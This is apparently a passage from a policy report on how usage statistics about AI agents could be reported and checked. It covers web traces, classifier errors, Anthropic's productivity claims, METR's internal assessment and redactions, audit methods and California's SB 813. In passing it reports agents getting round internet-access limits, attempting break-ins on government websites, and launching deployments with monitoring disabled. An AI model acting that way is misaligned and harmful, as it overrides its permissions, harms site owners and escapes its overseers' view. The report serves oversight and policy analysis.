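Agents also leave traces on other people's websites. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI research organisation Transluce in September 2026, presents evidence from a public service that scans web addresses for security threats. It identifies about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The agents appeared to be using the service to get around limits on their internet access.

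Three times, agents also tried to break into public data providers, including an Australian government website, while doing ordinary research tasks. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that these attempts succeeded. They linked two of the three to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. The day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

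OpenAI was in a far better position than any outsider to know what its agents had done, so the omission was more a failure of disclosure than of coverage. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further sites within hours of an earlier report on OpenAI's agents, amid concern about how little the leading developers disclose. Traces found by outsiders are most useful as a reason to ask a company about something its reports left out.

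These traces are much less useful for counting. The scanning service's public records are incomplete, and Cable and colleagues are less confident about the activity from November 2025 than about later activity. No one can say what share of all agents' work the 30,000 scans represent. Traces also often can't be attributed to a particular model or operator. One of two entries dated October 14 in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both as unknown. The other lists models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families, so traces can sometimes reveal agents built on models that American developers' reports would never cover.

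Security companies count agents' visits more systematically. HUMAN Security, which monitors automated traffic for websites, found in its monthly *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) that visits by agents rose 27% in August. The same edition reports a strong debut for OpenAI's Codex, so part of the rise may come from an agent that earlier figures did not include. Agents that pass as ordinary browsers are harder to count.

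### Whether reporting would push risky use elsewhere

Reporting duties are easiest to impose on companies that regulators can already find. An opponent could argue that the duties would burden Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclose the most, and drive risky customers to models whose use nobody reports. The published figures might then improve because they no longer included the worst uses.

Customers on OpenRouter moved to open-weight models while no law required statistics on agents, so the move is not evidence that such laws push customers to these models. Price is a more likely cause. The trend shows that customers can switch quickly and that many of the alternatives come from developers outside American law. In late November, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

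For most firms, the cost of reporting would be small compared with the existing price difference between closed and open-weight models. At OpenRouter's average prices, a firm that spends $1 million a year on closed models could buy the same number of tokens from open-weight models for about $100,000. A firm that has not switched to save $900,000 is unlikely to switch because its supplier raises prices slightly to cover reporting costs.

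Fraudsters care more about exposure than about price, and developers already monitor for misuse, so fraudsters have an incentive to use private models with or without a reporting law. A quarterly total that names no customers adds little to that incentive. Session identifiers and detailed logs would add more, so the objection that reporting drives fraudsters to private models is stronger against them.

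The risk also depends on who has to report. If only developers had to, a bank could keep its agents out of the statistics by switching to an open-weight model. If the duty fell on the bank, it would have to report on its agents whichever model it used, though it could still avoid this by handing the work to a small contractor.

Partial figures can inform readers who know what is missing. Suppose the companies that report recorded 100 million agent runs last year and 80 million this year, while runs outside the reports grew from 20 million to 60 million. The published total would fall by 20%, but the actual total would rise by 17%. A reader who knew that the figures excluded open-weight models, and who had seen those models' share rising in the routing data, would at least suspect that the total number of runs had not fallen.

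Incident rates based on company reports can be too high, because reports of harm also cover agents that no company reports on. If agents caused 28 serious incidents in 140 million runs this year, but companies reported only 80 million of those runs, dividing incidents by reported runs would give 3.5 per 10 million, when the true rate is 2. To match incidents to the reported runs, the regulator would have to leave out those involving agents that no company reports on, but it couldn't tell whether to exclude an incident whose model and operator are unknown.

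## Checking figures that companies report about themselves

Even when a company has complete records of its agents' activity, outsiders usually have to trust the statistics it draws from them. Those statistics can be mistaken, invented, or accurate but misleading because the company withheld less flattering ones. Technology companies have published all three kinds of statistics about their users.

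### A faulty dataset, a shelved report and an invented list

In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had given misinformation researchers incomplete data on how people in the United States interacted with posts and links. The data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the data did not match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook published that August.

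In April 2022 Twitter disclosed a smaller mistake. It had overstated its daily users for three years, by up to 1.9 million, or just under 1%, because when someone used one of several linked accounts, it counted all of them as active. A company could make a similar mistake with an agent that splits a job among several copies, by counting one interruption as an interruption of every copy.

Facebook's report on widely viewed content is also a precedent for selective reporting. The edition that Giglietto used covered the second quarter of 2021. Days after it came out, The New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared an edition for the first quarter and shelved it over concerns about how it would look. The most-viewed link in that edition was a news story about a doctor who died after receiving a Covid-19 vaccine. Nobody could have discovered the shelved edition by checking the numbers in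 the published one.

Charlie Javice, who founded Frank, a website that helped American students apply for financial aid, told JPMorgan Chase that the site had more than 4 million users when it had fewer than 300,000. When the bank asked for evidence, she had a data scientist generate a list of invented customers. JPMorgan bought the company for $175 million in 2021, then sent marketing emails to a sample of the list and found that most never arrived. A jury convicted Javice of fraud in 2025. An invented interruption rate would be harder to expose, because there would be no list of customers to contact.

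### When a model reads the logs

Statistics on agents can also be wrong because companies have a model label the tool calls, which are too numerous for people to read, and the model sometimes mislabels them. Because of such errors, Anthropic treats its estimate that people were involved in 73% of tool calls as an upper bound.

An auditor who knew how often the model errs could correct the figure. Suppose Claude catches every call that really involved a person, but also wrongly labels 20% of the others. (The 20% is an illustration, not a measured rate.) If *p* is the true share of calls that involved a person, then:

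0.73 = *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

*p* = (0.73 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 0.66

The true share with someone involved would be about 66%. The share with nobody involved, which is probably the one a regulator cares about, would be 34% instead of 27%, about a quarter larger.

The correction can also raise the figure. If Claude made the same false labels but also missed 10% of the calls that involved a person, the true share would be (0.73 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 76%. So 73% is an upper bound only if Claude rarely misses such calls.

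Measuring the error rate wouldn't take many calls. At a true share of 66%, a random sample of 1,200 would include about 400 with no person involved. Checking Claude's labels on those would measure the 20% error rate to within about four percentage points, which would put the corrected share between 64% and 68%. Establishing whether a person was involved in each call is harder, because Anthropic's researchers could neither read the records nor see any later review. Customers who agreed to take part could do both for their own agents.

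Small error rates matter much more for rare events. Claude judged 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible. If it caught every irreversible call but also gave that label to 0.5% of the reversible ones, the true share would be about 0.3%, and most of the calls it flagged would be reversible.

Replacing the classifier can also create a false trend. In the first example, a better classifier that mislabelled 10% of calls instead of 20% would lower the published figure from 73% to 70%, even though people were supervising agents no differently. A company could avoid this by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample and publishing both results.

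### The fourfold productivity claim

People's estimates of their own work can be as unreliable as a model's labels. In the system card (a published safety report) for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic cited a fourfold productivity gain among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the card did not define productivity, give the survey question or make clear how much the company believed the number.

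A fourfold gain from AI can mean different things depending on how the company defines it. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast, or as much as having four times as many employees. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last claim is much weaker, because last week's work may include many low-value tasks that people did only because AI made them easy.

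Redwood Research uses the first meaning to estimate how much faster AI progress would be. In its rough model, research speed is proportional to staff speed raised to the power 0.55, if computing power for experiments stays the same. Staff who work four times as fast would then make research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

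That is a large effect, and Redwood Research did not believe it. It guessed that staff were working as if 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula speeds up progress by only about 18%. It also disputed Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain Anthropic observed. By Redwood Research's model, a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. But the exponent in that model is uncertain. With the values of 0.3 and 0.7, which Redwood Research also finds somewhat plausible, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times.

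Anthropic later answered part of the criticism by supplying some of the missing detail. According to The Decoder, it reported in June that the median estimate in a survey of 130 people was a fourfold gain, and said it believed the real figure was lower. An estimate that the company itself considers too high is an odd basis for a headline number. Anthropic also cautioned that an eightfold rise in the amount of code its engineers produced overstated the benefit.

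METR (2026) had raised similar objections in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's own 2025 trial had shown this difficulty, as experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds programmers up, but the trial's design had become unreliable.

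Redwood Research wanted a third party to survey or interview staff at AI companies. By the autumn, METR was conducting interviews at Anthropic as part of a more ambitious effort.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on headcount, AI use, training and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. It also saw forecasts for a future model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

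Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and that month:

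| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because it also reflects different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. It could also mean Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

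METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

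If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times. Under Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to work as if they were about four times as fast to produce that gain. This suggests that the critics' own guesses became too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The figure doesn't show that the earlier survey was right, because Anthropic's models had improved since then.

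METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. AP (2026) reported without this qualification that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Under the agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

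Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This argument is more persuasive for Anthropic's training methods than it would be for an interruption rate, because a rival could use those methods to build a stronger model.

Deeper access seems to have come with more secrecy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR's staff saw far more for the November assessment but could show readers much less of what they relied on.

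Anthropic also dropped a planned check from the assessment partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, a split that Anthropic had published for one week in July. Pistillo and colleagues cite the dropped check, along with the redactions, as evidence that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough.

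Still, the access revealed a case of selective reporting that outsiders could not have found. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and judged this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted its uncertainty.

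The doubt matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

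### Seven means of checking

An inside evaluator is one of several ways to check a company's figures, and each works better against some kinds of error than others:

| Means | What it catches best | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published definitions and code | Mistakes in method, quiet changes of definition | False data fed into correct code | Some staff time; may reveal how a product works |
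| Sampled audits of logs | Errors in counting and labelling | Rare events, runs with no log | Auditors' time; users' privacy |
| Evaluators inside the company | Selective reporting | Whatever the company withholds | Months of expert time; dependence on access |
| Tamper-evident records | Later changes to a log | Entries that were false from the start | Engineering work |
| Billing or third-party data | Missing or invented activity | Approvals and interruptions | Low where the data already exist |
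| Whistleblowers | Falsification, deliberate omission | Errors that no employee has noticed | Legal protection; risk to the employee's career |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, but they deter falsification | Honest error | Enforcement; may discourage corrections |

If a company published its code, readers could see whether it counts a typed correction as an interruption, or subtracts the time an agent spends waiting for permission. Published code would also have given outside analysts a chance to spot Twitter's linked accounts.

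Audits of logs can check the rates of common events with a small sample. If a company reports that people interrupt 2% of turns and the true figure is 6%, a random sample of 500 turns should contain about 30 interruptions instead of 10. But if one turn in 10,000 does something dangerous, the same sample has a 95% chance of containing no examples. The auditor also has to choose the sample, from a list that includes unattended runs, because a company that chose the 500 turns itself could make almost any rate look right.

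Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the known results. An auditor could similarly carry out 200 runs on a company's product, interrupt 30 of them, and check whether the company's system counts 30 interruptions. This would test the counting from start to finish without exposing any customer's data, but it would not show whether someone had altered the total afterwards.

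Tamper-evident records make it possible to detect changes to the log behind a company's figures. The software gives each entry a short code, calculated from the entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry would change every code after it. If the company sends the latest code to an outside body each day, it can't later rewrite the log without creating a detectable mismatch. The outside body never needs to see the entries. This method can't detect activity that was never logged, and Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

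Billing records can reveal some of that missing activity, at least for paying customers. If a company reported 40% fewer tool calls from banks while banks' bills for the same agents rose by 10%, it would need to explain the difference, which might be due to higher prices or longer calls. A large customer could also compare the company's count for its account with its own logs, much as Giglietto compared two of Facebook's datasets. Bills don't show whether anyone pressed escape, so they are little help in checking intervention rates.

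METR's assessment suggests how much work it takes to evaluate a company from the inside. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, about half a year of one person's work, to address one main question at one company. Few organisations have the expertise, and their staff are attractive recruits for AI companies. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

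Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR and work with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that meets these conditions still needs the company's permission to see its internal data, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

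Evaluators may not be equipped to catch fraud. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example of this kind of scrutiny, and it relied on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared. METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

Employees may have the best chance of catching deliberate falsification. Frank's head of engineering refused a request to create the false customer data before JPMorgan bought the company, and could have warned the bank months before it sent any emails. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. It may not protect an engineer who compiles usage statistics, and reporting a false interruption rate for ordinary customers may not qualify. A reporting law would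 need to extend the protection to the people who produce the figures.

A reporting law would need to treat corrections leniently. Twitter restated its own user counts, and a large fine for doing so would have discouraged other companies from disclosing their errors. The law could waive penalties for honest mistakes that companies correct promptly, and reserve heavy fines for companies that knew a figure was false.

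### SB 813 and independent verification organisations

Someone has to decide who is qualified to check these figures. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluators. The state's SB 813, a 2026 law introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for independent verification organisations, which are state-approved private bodies that assess whether companies are controlling the risks of their AI systems.

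McNerney's original 2025 bill would have made certification by a verification body voluntary for AI companies. Certified companies would have found it easier to defend themselves in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Each verification body would have needed a plan covering, among other things, the risks of autonomous models, how companies would disclose incidents to it, and what data it would collect for public reporting.

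Certification could indirectly verify the usage figures that companies report. A body assessing a payments agent might require the company to disclose how often people approve the payments, then check the answer against a sample of the logs. If it required the same figure from every company it certified, it could publish a combined figure without naming any of them.

But verifying that risks are under control differs from auditing statistics. A verifier could be satisfied by tests and written procedures without asking how long the agents run. Verifiers could also define an intervention differently, and companies that can choose between them might favour whichever requires less. To make the figures comparable, the state would have to set the definitions and require every verifier to use them.
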